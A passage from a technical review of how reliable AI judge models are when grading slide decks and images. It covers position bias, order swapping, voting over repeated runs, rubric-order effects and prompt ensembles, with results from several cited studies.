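A judge may look at the image without assessing the quality named in the rubric. *VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 309 questions made from figures in 109 computer vision papers. Each question shows results from two to four methods, without the methods' names, and asks which is best on one criterion, such as sharpness or complete shapes. The correct answer is the result that the source paper claimed was best.

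Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 21 judges, at 68.6%, and GPT-5.5 scored 63%. Guessing would give 32.2%, and the best automatic measure of image quality reached 41.7%.

The authors usually claimed that their own method was best, so an answer marked wrong may be a fair disagreement with them. Two people with experience in computer vision answered 126 of the questions. When they made a choice, one agreed with the authors 58.4% of the time and the other 68.2%. On the 47 questions where both people agreed with the authors, which are the clearest cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed 80.9% of the time.

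Vu and colleagues then changed the questions for six of the judges. With blank images, accuracy fell to about chance, so the judges depended on the images. But when the question asked only which result was better overall, the judges kept 86% to 97% of their accuracy. Many of their choices also changed with the order of the options.

This suggests that when a rubric asks for separate scores for colour, layout and text, the scores may all reflect one general impression. The experiment doesn't prove that, because the best method in a figure may be best on several criteria at once. A stronger test would use pairs in which different criteria favour different results, such as a slide with excellent colours and a bad layout beside one with bad colours and an excellent layout.

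On questions where the original figure included a reference image, adding that image raised accuracy by 4.9 to 9.8 percentage points for four of the five larger judge models. It lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 8.8 points, perhaps because another image made the task harder to follow.

### Resolution, montages and long decks

Rendering a slide at low resolution hides some faults from the judge. A standard widescreen slide is 960 points wide, so an image 960 pixels wide has one pixel per point. The lower-case letters in a 10-point footer are then about 5 pixels high. In a montage with four slides across 1,920 pixels, each slide is 480 pixels wide and the same letters are 2 or 3 pixels high, which is too small for any model to spot a misspelling reliably.

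The settings of the model's service can also affect the results. Kang and colleagues left image detail on automatic, so some errors in their test may come from the resolution instead of the model. Published results from a VLM judge should include the image size and detail setting along with the model's name.

A grader can check each slide at full size for clipped text and overlaps, a montage of the deck for consistent style, and the text of all the slides for the order of the argument. This takes 22 requests for a 20-slide deck instead of one.

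Checking slides separately also gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. At ReDeck's rate of 8% per clean slide, a flawless 20-slide deck has an 81% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. Real defects can be much rarer than in a test set. Kim and colleagues found new visual defects on only 3.7% of the edited slides they inspected. At that defect rate and with ReDeck's error rates, about seven in ten flagged slides would be clean. This is another reason to have a program or a person confirm a reported defect before it triggers an automatic repair.

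## Does changing the order remove position bias?

A judge model that can detect a page's faults may still choose between two decks partly by their order in the prompt. Repeating the comparison with the decks swapped exposes this bias, and combining the two results can cancel it. The bias cancels completely if it is equally strong in both orders. Swapping doesn't correct errors in the model's assessment of the decks themselves, and prompts with three or more candidates have another weakness that reordering doesn't fix.

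The experiments below used generated images, figures from research papers or plain text, not slides. Comparing two decks puts many more images in the prompt, so anyone grading decks needs to measure the bias again.

### Consistency and fairness

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, distinguish two properties of a judge. *Position consistency* is how often it picks the same answer after the two answers swap places. *Preference fairness* is which position the judge favours, and by how much. Across over 150,000 verdicts from 15 text judges, position bias varied a lot between judges and tasks. It depended strongly on the gap in quality between the two answers, but only weakly on their length.

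The *flip rate* is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same slot in both orders, and so prefers a different candidate each time. If the judge must always choose a winner, consistency is 1 minus the flip rate. If ties are allowed, the judge can also prefer candidate A in one order and call a tie in the other, which is neither a flip nor a consistent verdict.

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had twelve judges compare 2,205 pairs of text answers in seven languages, in both orders and with ties allowed.

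| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | First slot wins both times | Second slot wins both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | 83.2% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.9% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68.1% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.1% | 45.7% | 3.5% |
| Average of all twelve | 64.8% | 15.0% | 4.2% |

Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B are about equally consistent, but only Llama clearly favors the first slot. If a benchmark always put the same system first, Llama would give that system an advantage. Qwen3 32B's errors would go in both directions and largely cancel out over many pairs.

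### A model with two numbers

A simple model shows what each remedy does. Suppose the judge prefers deck A to deck B by an amount *d*, and being first in the prompt is worth *b*. If *p* is the probability that the judge picks A, the log-odds for A are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and

log-odds for A = *d* + *b* when A comes first, and *d* − *b* when A comes second.

If *d* = 0.4 and *b* = 1, the log-odds are 1.4 when A comes first, and the judge picks A in 80% of calls. When A comes second, the log-odds are −0.6 and the judge picks A in 35% of calls. Without position bias, it would pick A in 60%.

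The remedy that needs the fewest calls is to choose one order at random for each pair, which takes only one call. A then wins about 58% of the time, the average of its 80% and 35% win rates in the two orders.

Another remedy is to ask in both orders and count a disagreement as a tie. If the two answers are independent, A wins both times in 28% of cases (0.80 × 0.35) and B in 13%, which leaves 59% as ties. With half a point for each tie, A again gets 58%, so the second call doesn't change the average score, but it does show which verdicts depend on the order. A wins 69% of the pairs that have a winner. The bias *b* affects only the number of ties and not that figure, because the odds that A rather than B wins both times are *e*^(*d*+*b*) × *e*^(*d*−*b*) = *e*^(2*d*).

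The last remedy is to add the log-odds from the two orders: (*d* + *b*) + (*d* − *b*) = 2*d*. Here the sum is positive (0.8), so A wins every time. This also takes two calls, but it requires the judge's probabilities as well as its answers. Open models provide these probabilities, but a closed service may return only text.

| First-place advantage *b* | One random order: A wins | Both orders: A wins / tie / B wins | Summed log-odds |
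|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 36% / 48% / 16% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 58% | 28% / 59% / 13% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 52% | 7% / 90% / 3% | 0.8 |

In the first row, a judge with no position bias still picks a different deck in almost half of its pairs when the order is swapped, because the decks are close and its answers are partly random. A high flip rate therefore doesn't prove position bias, and the direction of the flips is better evidence. Each slot wins both times in 24% of pairs when *b* = 0, but when *b* = 1 the first slot wins both times in 52% and the second in 7%.

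At temperature 0, most of this randomness disappears but the bias remains. The judge in the example would pick whichever deck came first, so the tie rule would never produce a winner. Such a judge changes its verdict when the order changes on every pair where the bias is larger than the difference between the decks. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that position matters most when the candidates are close in quality.

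### When the advantage changes

The advantage *b* can differ from pair to pair and still cancel, as long as it is the same in both orders of each pair. Suppose instead that the advantage is *b*₁ when A comes first and *b*₂ when B does. The sum is then 2*d* + *b*₁ − *b*₂. With *d* = 0.4, *b*₁ = 1 and *b*₂ = 2, the sum is −0.2, so B wins although the judge prefers A. This could happen if, for example, a deck full of pictures gained more from coming first than a plain one did.

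The advantage also depends on the rest of the prompt. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four judges compared summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian* and had to choose a winner. Some prompts put the article before the two summaries, others after. The table shows how often each slot won in both orders.

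| Judge | Article first: first slot / second slot | Article last: first slot / second slot |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% / 1.0% | 7.2% / 25.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.4% / 11.7% | 8.4% / 40.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.7% / 17.3% | 10.2% / 35.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.3% / 5.9% | 11.3% / 12.3% |

The flip rate, the sum of the two figures, ranged from 24% to 53%. In seven of the eight cases, the judge leaned towards the summary next to the article. A deck grader's prompt also contains a brief and perhaps a source document, so moving either one could reverse the bias in the same way.

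The favoured position can also change with the number of candidates. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on generated images. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM, favoured the first image when it compared two. When it chose among three, it picked the last one 48.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected by chance.

These results make it unsafe to measure a judge's bias once and keep subtracting that number. Swapping the order avoids this because it measures the bias again on each pair. It works only if everything else in the prompt, including the brief and the instructions, stays in the same place in both calls.

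### How much accuracy a swap adds

Chang and colleagues also tested five open judges on 729 pairs of generated images from MJ-Bench. People had marked which image in each pair better matched the caption, and every judge did better when that image came first.

| Judge | Preferred image first | Preferred image second | One random order | Summed log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.6% | 45.1% | 65.8% | 70.1% |
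| Qwen3-VL-32B | 78.6% | 57.2% | 67.9% | 70.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 86.4% | 43.3% | 64.8% | 70.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 83.2% | 49.7% | 66.4% | 69.4% |
| UnifiedReward 7B | 68.4% | 61.0% | 64.7% | 64.5% |

Summing the log-odds from both orders removes Qwen3-VL-8B's 41.5-point gap between the orders, but raises accuracy by only 4.3 points. If all the flips favour the first image, the judge is right in both orders on 45.1% of the pairs, wrong in both on 13.4%, and flips on the other 41.5%. Choosing an order at random gets half of the flipping pairs right, which contributes 20.8 points to accuracy. Summing the log-odds gets about 60% of them right, which contributes 25.0 points. The judge's probabilities therefore contained some information about which image was better in these pairs, but not much.

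By the same calculation, the tie rule would leave 41.5% of the pairs undecided and be right on 77% of the rest. A grader who wants a winner for every pair should sum the log-odds, but one who can send difficult pairs to a person may prefer the tie rule.

UnifiedReward had the smallest gap between the two orders, and summing its log-odds brought no gain. For a judge like that, the extra call could be more useful for comparing another pair of decks.

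A fixed order can bias results more than a random one. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B's pairwise verdicts as the reward for training an image generator. The generator made eight images per prompt, and they always showed the judge the lower-numbered image of each pair first. The average reward fell from 0.625 for the first image in a group to 0.376 for the last, although the numbering was unrelated to quality. A slide benchmark that always puts its own system first would introduce the same kind of error.

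Most of these judges favour the first image, and in 2023 Zheng and colleagues found the same tendency in most of the text judges they tested. But in the PRIMEAPE results, GPT-5 slightly favoured the second answer. The strength of the bias can also vary by criterion. Mikhailov and colleagues found that the average bias was more than three times as strong for relevance as for how natural an answer sounded.

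### Letting the judge call a tie

Letting the judge call a tie, which could help if position decides close calls, had mixed results when Zarei and colleagues tried it with the summaries. In the layout with the article first, allowing ties cut GPT-5 mini's flip rate from 27.1% to 12.8%. But on another 26.4% of pairs, it preferred a summary in one order and called a tie in the other, so its total disagreement between orders rose to 39.2%. Total disagreement rose in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout.

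Adding an "equal" option in the article-first layout raised DeepSeek-V3.1's disagreement from 53.2% to 69.8%, although the model chose "equal" for only one of 1,200 pairs. The option therefore changed how the model chose between the summaries.

Zarei and colleagues got better results by asking the judge about one criterion at a time, such as fluency or informativeness, and having it write an analysis of both summaries before choosing. Adding the analysis and the option of a tie cut disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging each criterion without either.

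Much of this consistency came from ties. The judges called a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and named the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. Nobody rated the summaries by hand, so it isn't clear how many of the ties were fair. A benchmark that reports only its flip rate would make this method look better than it is, so it should also report the share of pairs with a consistent winner.

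Text similarity also did little to predict which pairs would flip. Summaries in the flipping pairs had an average similarity of 0.876, compared with 0.868 in the pairs with consistent verdicts. This doesn't contradict Shi and colleagues, because similarly worded summaries can differ in quality, but a grader can't save calls by swapping the order only within similarly worded pairs.

### Why a vote over orders can score worse

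In VisionQ, judges pick the best result from a figure in a computer vision paper. Vu and colleagues rotated the two to four options through every slot and took the option with the most votes. For five of the six judges, this vote agreed with the papers' authors less often than a single call did.

| Judge | Single call | Average over orders | Vote over orders | Same choice in every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
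| Gemma 4 E4B | 45.6% | 44.4% | 36.9% | 20.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 53.7% | 54.1% | 47.6% | 41.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% | 51.5% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 58.6% | 59.8% | 56.3% | 44.3% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 61.2% | 60.9% | 57.6% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 69.2% | 67.6% | 64.7% |

This result is weaker evidence against changing the order than it looks, because the vote counts every tie as a wrong answer. With two options there are only two orders, so the vote ties whenever the judge changes its answer between them. In the worked example above, the same rule would cut the judge's accuracy from 58% to 28% without any change in the judge. Averaging over orders doesn't count ties as wrong, and its accuracy stayed within four points of the single call's for all six judges. Only the two smallest judges lost clearly more accuracy under the vote than sampling error could explain.

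The results still show that reordering doesn't automatically raise accuracy. The three Gemma judges changed their choices often but didn't clearly favor the last slot, so there was little consistent bias for reordering to cancel.

On a separate set of 538 questions, Vu and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities over all the orders instead of counting votes. This raised Gemma 4 E4B's accuracy from 47.0% to 56.7%, using 2.8 calls per question. PriDe, a method that estimates the model's preference for each slot in advance and subtracts it, added only 0.9 points. The difference between the vote and the averaged probabilities fits the two-number model, because a vote ignores how strongly the judge favored its answer in each order.

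Training can move this extra work from grading to development. Vu and colleagues trained the same small model on questions with the options in every rotated order, and its accuracy with a single call rose from 50.4% to 61.0%. Training without the reordered copies added only 2.0 percentage points.

### Keeping only unanimous verdicts

Some systems have to show a user one result, so a bad choice matters more than a benchmark error. Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, tested this with 300 requests for images of particular cultures. For each request, a judge picked one of three or four generated images. Seo then looked up people's ratings, from 0 to 1, of how well the chosen image matched the request.

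The judge, Qwen3-VL-4B, chose the first image in 48.8% of calls, compared with 27.8% expected by chance. When Seo rotated the images through three orders, its choice changed on 59.7% of requests. For one request, for an image of a Chilean family at lunch, it chose whichever image came first, so the order determined whether the user would receive an image that people rated 0.00, 0.50 or 0.83.

A random pick would average 0.730 and a perfect one 0.929. The judge's original choices were only 0.039 better than random. Seo compared several ways of using the three orders:

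| Rule | Requests with an answer | Gain over a random pick |
|---|---|---|
| One order | 100% | 0.039 |
| Majority of three orders | 100% | 0.065 |
| At least two orders agree | 80.7% | 0.094 |
| All three orders agree | 40.3% | 0.141 |

On the 179 requests without a unanimous choice, the judge's original picks were slightly worse than random. The images in the unanimous cases differed a little more in quality, which left more room for a bad choice, so those cases weren't simply easier. Keeping only unanimous choices therefore worked well for this judge, but it leaves the system without an answer for six requests in ten.

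The unanimity filter worked badly for a larger judge with 8 billion parameters, which had almost no position bias. Most of the decisions the filter discarded were good. Anyone who adds a unanimity rule to a deck generator should therefore check the decisions it rejects as well as those it keeps, and check again after changing the judge.

Seo also changed the output format and the letters labelling the images, and the preference for early slots remained. But the cause can differ between judges. Chang and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B choose among three numbered images, then reversed the numbers without moving the images. The last image's share of wins fell from 45% to 19%, while the image now numbered 3 won 66% of the time. Much of that judge's apparent position bias was therefore a preference for the number 3. An ordinary swap cancels both effects because the images move while the labels stay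 with the slots.

### What a third candidate can change

Changing the order of the candidates can cancel only the bias caused by their position. Biases caused by the candidates' own features, such as length, remain. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons before they equalised the lengths and 57% afterwards. Swapping the summaries would not have revealed this effect, because the longer one is longer in either position.

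Listwise judging has another problem, which Chang and colleagues call *candidate-set sensitivity*. Suppose a judge picks deck A from A, B and C. If deck D is added, and the judge considers it worse than both A and B, the judge should still pick A but may now pick B.

To measure this, Chang and colleagues took the three images that people had ranked highest for each of 300 prompts and added a fourth. The judge had scored the added image at least a point lower than A and B, and had preferred each of them to it in both orders. The researchers tried up to fifty such images per prompt, one at a time, and checked whether the choice of image changed the winner. For comparison, they did the same with fifty near-identical copies of one bad image.

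With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, the winner depended on the added image for 40.1% of the prompts, compared with 9.0% with the copies. The difference between these two rates was 22 to 31 percentage points across five open judges. Averaging over four orders did little to reduce this difference, which fell from 31.1 to 26.3 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and rose from 22.4 to 24.7 for the larger Qwen3-VL model.

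These figures overstate how often a single extra candidate would change the result, because they come from searching fifty images for one that does. One bad image changed the winner about as often as a plain grey square did. The effect was also much smaller when the original images differed clearly in quality, at 8.8 points for Qwen3-VL-32B. The images that most affected Qwen3-VL-8B had no clear effect on Claude Opus 5.5, the only closed judge in the study, but that test was too small to show that closed judges are unaffected.

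For slides, the risk is greatest when systems are close in quality. If a benchmark ranks four systems by putting all their decks in one prompt, the choice between the best two may depend on which weak systems are included.

### Swap-Pair

Chang and colleagues' solution, Swap-Pair, never shows the judge more than two candidates at once. It works as follows:

1. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and a program adds the log-odds. A positive sum for A means that A beats B.
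2. The program removes every *covered* candidate. A candidate is covered if some rival beats it and also beats everything that it beats. The program repeats this until no covered candidate remains.
3. The survivors get one point for each win against another survivor and half a point for each tie. The size of the summed log-odds breaks a tie for first place.

The second step is needed because a judge's preferences can form a circle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Each has one win, and A ranks first on the size of its margins. Then D is added, which beats A but loses to B and C. If the program counted wins with D included, B and C would have two each and A would lose first place. But C beats both D and A, the only candidate that D beats, so D is covered. The program therefore removes D, and A stays first.

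Swap-Pair guarantees that adding a covered candidate never changes the winner, provided the results of the other pairs stay the same. Any candidate that loses to all the others is covered. Reordering the candidates can't change the winner either, except in an exact tie. This stability doesn't make the choice accurate, because Swap-Pair will reliably choose an ugly deck if the judge prefers ugly decks.

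In practice it also chose better images. Chang and colleagues compared several ways of using Qwen3-VL-8B to pick one image from a group. In the table, a score of 0% is equal to a random pick and 100% is equal to picking the best image in the group. For one column, a model trained to predict people's preferences scored the images. For the other, people rated a different set of images themselves.

| Method | Calls for eight images | By preference model | By human ratings |
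|---|---|---|---|
| Score each image alone | 8 | 43.1% | 31.0% |
| All images in one prompt | 1 | 47.5% | 27.6% |
| All images, averaged over rotated orders | 8 | 58.0% | 33.8% |
| Pairs in one order | 28 | 47.7% | 30.7% |
| Pairs in both orders, disagreement is a tie | 56 | 56.1% | 35.1% |
| Swap-Pair | 56 | 64.2% | 38.0% |

Most of Swap-Pair's lead over the tie rule comes from summing the log-odds. Without removing covered candidates, Swap-Pair still scored 62.7%, as measured by the preference model. Averaging the single prompt over rotated orders was a good compromise because it achieved about nine-tenths of Swap-Pair's score using a seventh of the calls.

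Judging every pair twice is slower. Eight images took 4.9 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for a single prompt. Eight images need 56 calls, but stopping as soon as the winner is certain reduces that to about 24. Four decks would need 12 calls even without stopping early.

### The order of the rubric

Scoring each deck alone means the decks have no order, but the prompt still lists the possible scores and their meanings. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favour a score because of its place in that list. They used six open judges and plain text, including news summaries and short stories.

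The test used ten orderings of a five-point rubric, with each score appearing twice in each position. An unbiased judge would therefore pick each position 20% of the time. On the news summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the score listed first 11.5% of the time and the score listed last 31.4% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite bias, picking the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B's choices were almost even. Listing the scores from 1 to 5 would therefore tend to raise Gemma's scores and lower those of GPT-OSS-20B.

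Averaging scores over the ten orders, instead of over ten runs in the usual order, changed which of four answers scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may be broken ties. A judge at temperature 0 mostly repeats the same whole-number score when the order is fixed, but averaging over different orders can separate two answers that both got a 4.

Scores averaged over several orders agreed better with human ratings in eight of twelve comparisons, mainly for judges with a strong position bias, and clearly worse in none. Averaging over three orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten orders gave, while repeating a single order ten times gave 8% of it. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect, but adding a worked example for each end of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

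Five of the six judges were more biased on a two-point scale than on a five-point scale, so short scales don't avoid the problem. Xu and colleagues didn't test yes/no checklists, but their result is a reason to try some items with "no" before "yes" and see whether the answers change.

The order of the criteria also matters when a judge scores several in one request, as with the SlidesWeaver prompt. Moving a criterion up or down the list changed its average score by up to 0.8 points out of 5, and the effect was statistically significant in 58 of 60 tests. Asking about each criterion in a separate request removes this influence, but in Mikhailov and colleagues' tests on text, separate requests barely changed agreement with people when the judges gave only verdicts, and lowered agreement by 3 points on a 100-point scale when they also had to give reasons.

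## What do repeated runs and majority votes correct?

Unlike an order swap, a repeated run sends the same prompt again. Repetition can therefore reduce noise, but it can't correct an error that most runs share. A majority vote can even make such an error more likely than it is in a single run.

### Why the same request gets different verdicts

A judge writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At temperatures above 0, it picks each token partly at random. If "A" has a probability of 60% and "B" 40%, four runs in ten will choose B. When the judge writes its reasons first, a small early difference in wording can lead to a different verdict.

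At temperature 0 the judge takes the most likely token, yet repeated answers sometimes differ. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change when a service processes several users' requests together. The difference can change the judge's choice of token only if the top two tokens are almost equally likely. Yagubyan (2026) suggests this kind of cause in *The Coin Flip Judge?* for the differences that remained at temperature 0.

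Some services don't let users choose the temperature. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) tested 18 multimodal models in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, and the services for Anthropic's and OpenAI's reasoning models rejected the temperature setting.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a judge has a probability *p* of being right about a pair of decks, and its runs are independent. A majority of three is right if all three runs are right or exactly two are:

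*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If a judge is right in 70% of its runs and the runs are independent, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time. Five runs raise this to 84% and eleven to 92%. Voting lowers accuracy when the judge is right in less than half of its runs. For example, if a judge flags a small fault in 40% of its runs, a majority of three flags it only 35% of the time.

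A judge's overall accuracy doesn't show how much voting will help. One judge might have a 70% chance of being right about each pair on each run. Another might repeat its answer to a given pair on every run and be right on 70% of the pairs. A majority vote over three independent runs raises the first judge's accuracy to 78% and leaves the second's at 70%.

Repeated runs share position bias. In the earlier worked example, the judge prefers deck A by 0.4 in log-odds, and coming first adds 1. If A is better but always comes second, it loses 64.6% of single calls and 71% of three-run votes. The table shows how often the better deck wins.

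| Order of the decks | 1 run | 3 runs | 11 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse deck always first | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| One random order, kept for every run | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| New random order for each run | 58% | 62% | 70% |

Choosing the order of the two decks at random once and keeping it for every run barely reduces position bias, because extra runs mostly repeat the preference for whichever deck came first. Choosing a new random order for each run turns the bias into noise, which voting can reduce. Using both orders equally often is better still, because three random draws put the same deck first every time in a quarter of cases.

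### How often verdicts change

Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of text answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. The table shows the share of runs that differed from the judge's most common verdict. This share is different from the flip rate defined earlier, which compares verdicts between two orders.

| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median question | 4% | 6% |
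| Least stable question | 46% | 56% |
| Average at temperature 0, ten runs | 2.8% | 7.9% |

The figure can exceed 50% because the judges could also choose a tie. The order of the answers varied at random between runs, so some of these changes may come from position bias.

Most of the instability came from about half the questions. On average, a single run matched the 50-run verdict 86.6% of the time. Three runs were enough for 90% agreement, and eleven were enough for 95%. On the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and 50 runs weren't enough for 95%.

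The remaining mismatches are differences from the judge's own majority, which may be wrong, although Yagubyan describes them as incorrect outcomes. Many of the pairs were also close. When the judges scored the answers separately, the average gap within a pair was only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. For pairs this close, reporting a tie makes more sense than collecting 50 votes.

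*PPTBench* (Wang, Chi and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence for slides. AI agents rebuilt diagrams from research papers as editable PowerPoint slides, and GPT-5.6 Luna checked whether each slide kept the diagram's meaning and was legible. Three people also graded 200 of the slides pass or fail.

Luna's three runs all agreed on 175 of the 200 slides. A second set of three runs gave the same majority verdict as the first on 192 slides, or 96%. But Luna's majority verdict matched the human majority on only 173, or 86.5%. Even if all eight changes between the two sets had been corrections, 19 of the 27 disagreements with the human majority would have remained. Most of the disagreement was therefore stable, and more votes wouldn't have removed it.

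### Separating chance from order

A verdict that changes after an order swap might have changed without it. To separate the effect of order from run-to-run variation, Paruchuri and colleagues asked two Gemini models the same questions six times in one order and six times in different orders, at temperature 0. The models were answering questions rather than judging documents. The table shows the share of questions on which at least one of the six answers differed.

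| Material reordered | Model | Same order | Different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical images | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 10% |
| Medical images | Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 14% |
| Passages of medical evidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 20% |
| Passages of medical evidence | Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 21% |

Subtracting the same-order percentage from the different-order one gives a rough estimate of the effect of order. For Flash and the medical images, the difference is only 4 points, so without the same-order runs, most of the instability would have looked like order bias. At temperatures of 0.7 and above, the two percentages came close to each other. Measurements of a deck judge's flip rate should therefore also include some pairs repeated without swapping.

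Paruchuri and colleagues also asked six closed models each question three times in every order and took the majority answer for each order. This changed the share of questions with order-dependent answers by no more than 4 percentage points, so most of the order sensitivity remained.

They also tried voting across orders with the two Gemini models. Average accuracy rose from 62.9% with one call to 64.8% with a vote over three orders, but a vote over six reached only 64.0%. Asking twice and giving no answer when the replies differed also reached 64.8%, but only on the roughly 80% of questions that were answered.

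### Votes, averages and probabilities

A majority vote suits yes/no items, while an average suits scores. *3DCodeVerse* (2026), which grades computer-generated 3D objects, combines its runs this way. Taking the most common score instead would discard useful information. Suppose a judge gives these probabilities to the possible scores for two decks:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
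| Deck A | 5% | 55% | 40% | 4 | 4.35 |
| Deck B | 35% | 60% | 5% | 4 | 3.70 |

At temperature 0, both decks get a 4, and ten repeated requests give almost all 4s. At temperature 1, the average of many runs approaches the mean in the last column. If the service returns the probabilities, a program can calculate that mean from a single call as Σ *s* × *p*(*s*), where *p*(*s*) is the probability of score *s*.

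*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared using the mean of a judge's distribution with using its most likely judgment, across four judges and pairs of text answers with known human preferences. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When judges scored answers separately and gave no reasons, using the mean raised accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

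Ties explain much of this gain. Llama's most likely scores were equal for 35% of the pairs, and on those pairs the mean chose the better answer 69% of the time.

Asking for written reasons before the score made the mean less useful. GPT-4o's probabilities were then usually concentrated on one score, and their spread was less than half as wide. These probabilities reflect only the uncertainty left after one particular line of reasoning, so capturing the rest requires new runs with newly written reasons. Leaving out the reasons isn't always better, because smaller judges often needed them to choose directly between two answers.

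Averaging a judge's repeated scores for slides modestly improves its agreement with people. In *ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026), AI agents rebuilt research figures as slides, and GPT-5.4 scored each of 10,000 slides three times. Its scores agreed with people's preferences in 72.4% of comparisons after one run and 75.1% after averaging three. The 75.1% excludes 39 ties, and counting those as misses would reduce the gain from 2.7 points to about 1.7.

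For fault detection, a grader can also keep every fault that any run reports. If a judge reports a fault in 40% of its runs, at least one of three independent runs will report it 78% of the time. But keeping every report also raises a false alarm rate of 8% per run to 22%, while a majority vote lowers it to 2%. PPTBench uses a majority vote for its pass/fail checks but keeps minor faults that only one run reported. Of the spacing faults it recorded, 73.3% appeared in only one run, compared with 6.8% of the unexpected line breaks. A majority vote would have discarded most of the spacing faults, whether or not they were real.

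The choice of voting rule can change a score more than the noise between runs does. GPT-6 Astra's best PPTBench result was 77.3 out of 100 with a majority vote. Requiring all three runs to pass a slide would have lowered it to 70.2, while requiring only one would have raised it to 80.6. Papers should therefore report the voting rule with the score.

### Changing the wording instead

Repeated runs also share the wording of the prompt. Yagubyan wrote two versions of the same instructions and tested them with both judges on ten questions, with 20 runs for each combination. The majority verdict differed between the versions in 5 of 20 cases. Some of these cases were probably close to a tie, so chance may account for part of the difference.

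A *prompt ensemble* averages over several wordings. Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues, in *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (2025), had GPT-4o compare generated images using different versions of one instruction. Their own method gives each version a weight that depends on the kind of image:

*P* = Σ *s*(*g*) Σ *w*(*g*, *k*) *p*(*k*),

where *s*(*g*) is how well the image fits group *g*, *w*(*g*, *k*) is the weight of prompt *k* in that group, and *p*(*k*) is the judge's probability with that prompt. A small set of pairs with human verdicts determines the weights. In one example, instructions to act as a landscape artist had the highest weight for pictures of fields and skies.

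The results below are for ten prompts and 20 labelled pairs. Calibration error is the average gap between a judge's confidence and its accuracy. A judge with zero calibration error would be right on 90% of the pairs where it is 90% confident.

| Method | Calls per pair | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random prompt | 1 | 66.7% | 0.260 |
| Best prompt on the labelled pairs | 1 | 81.2% | 0.127 |
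| Plain average | 10 | 80.4% | 0.142 |
| Same weights for all images | 10 | 81.0% | 0.114 |
| Weights by kind of image | 10 | 82.0% | 0.091 |

Choosing one good prompt gave almost all of the gain in accuracy at a tenth of the cost per pair. The ensembles are more useful when confidence matters, for example when a grader sends uncertain pairs to a person. On pairs where neither image should have been better, the ideal confidence was 50%. A random prompt averaged 83.9% confidence, compared with 65.6% for the plain average and 70.5% for the average weighted by kind of image.

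The experiment didn't include ten repeats of one prompt, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from varying the wording. In the rubric experiment by Xu and colleagues, changing the order of the listed scores helped far more than repeating one order. But different wordings can still share an error. If the judge favors pictures under every wording, averaging the scores will still underrate a good deck without pictures.

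### More runs or more documents?

A benchmark with a fixed budget can judge each document several times or judge more documents. For a system's average score, the standard error (the typical error from chance) is

√[(*D*² + *R*²/*m*)/*n*],

where *n* is the number of documents, *m* is the number of runs for each, *D* is the standard deviation of scores between documents, and *R* is the standard deviation between runs on one document. Extra runs reduce only the second term, while extra documents reduce both.

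In Fan and colleagues' study, the average standard deviation between runs was 3.0 to 3.8 points out of 100, depending on the system. The intraclass correlation, here roughly the share of variance due to real differences between slides, was 0.78 to 0.89. *R* = 3.3 and *D* = 8 fit these results.

The last column in the table below is for comparing two systems on the same briefs. Difficult briefs tend to lower both systems' scores, so the gap between the systems varies less than the scores do. The calculation replaces *D* with the standard deviation of that gap, assumed here to be 5 points, and replaces *R*² with 2*R*² because both scores contain noise.

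| Briefs | Runs per document | Error in one system's average | Error in the gap between two systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
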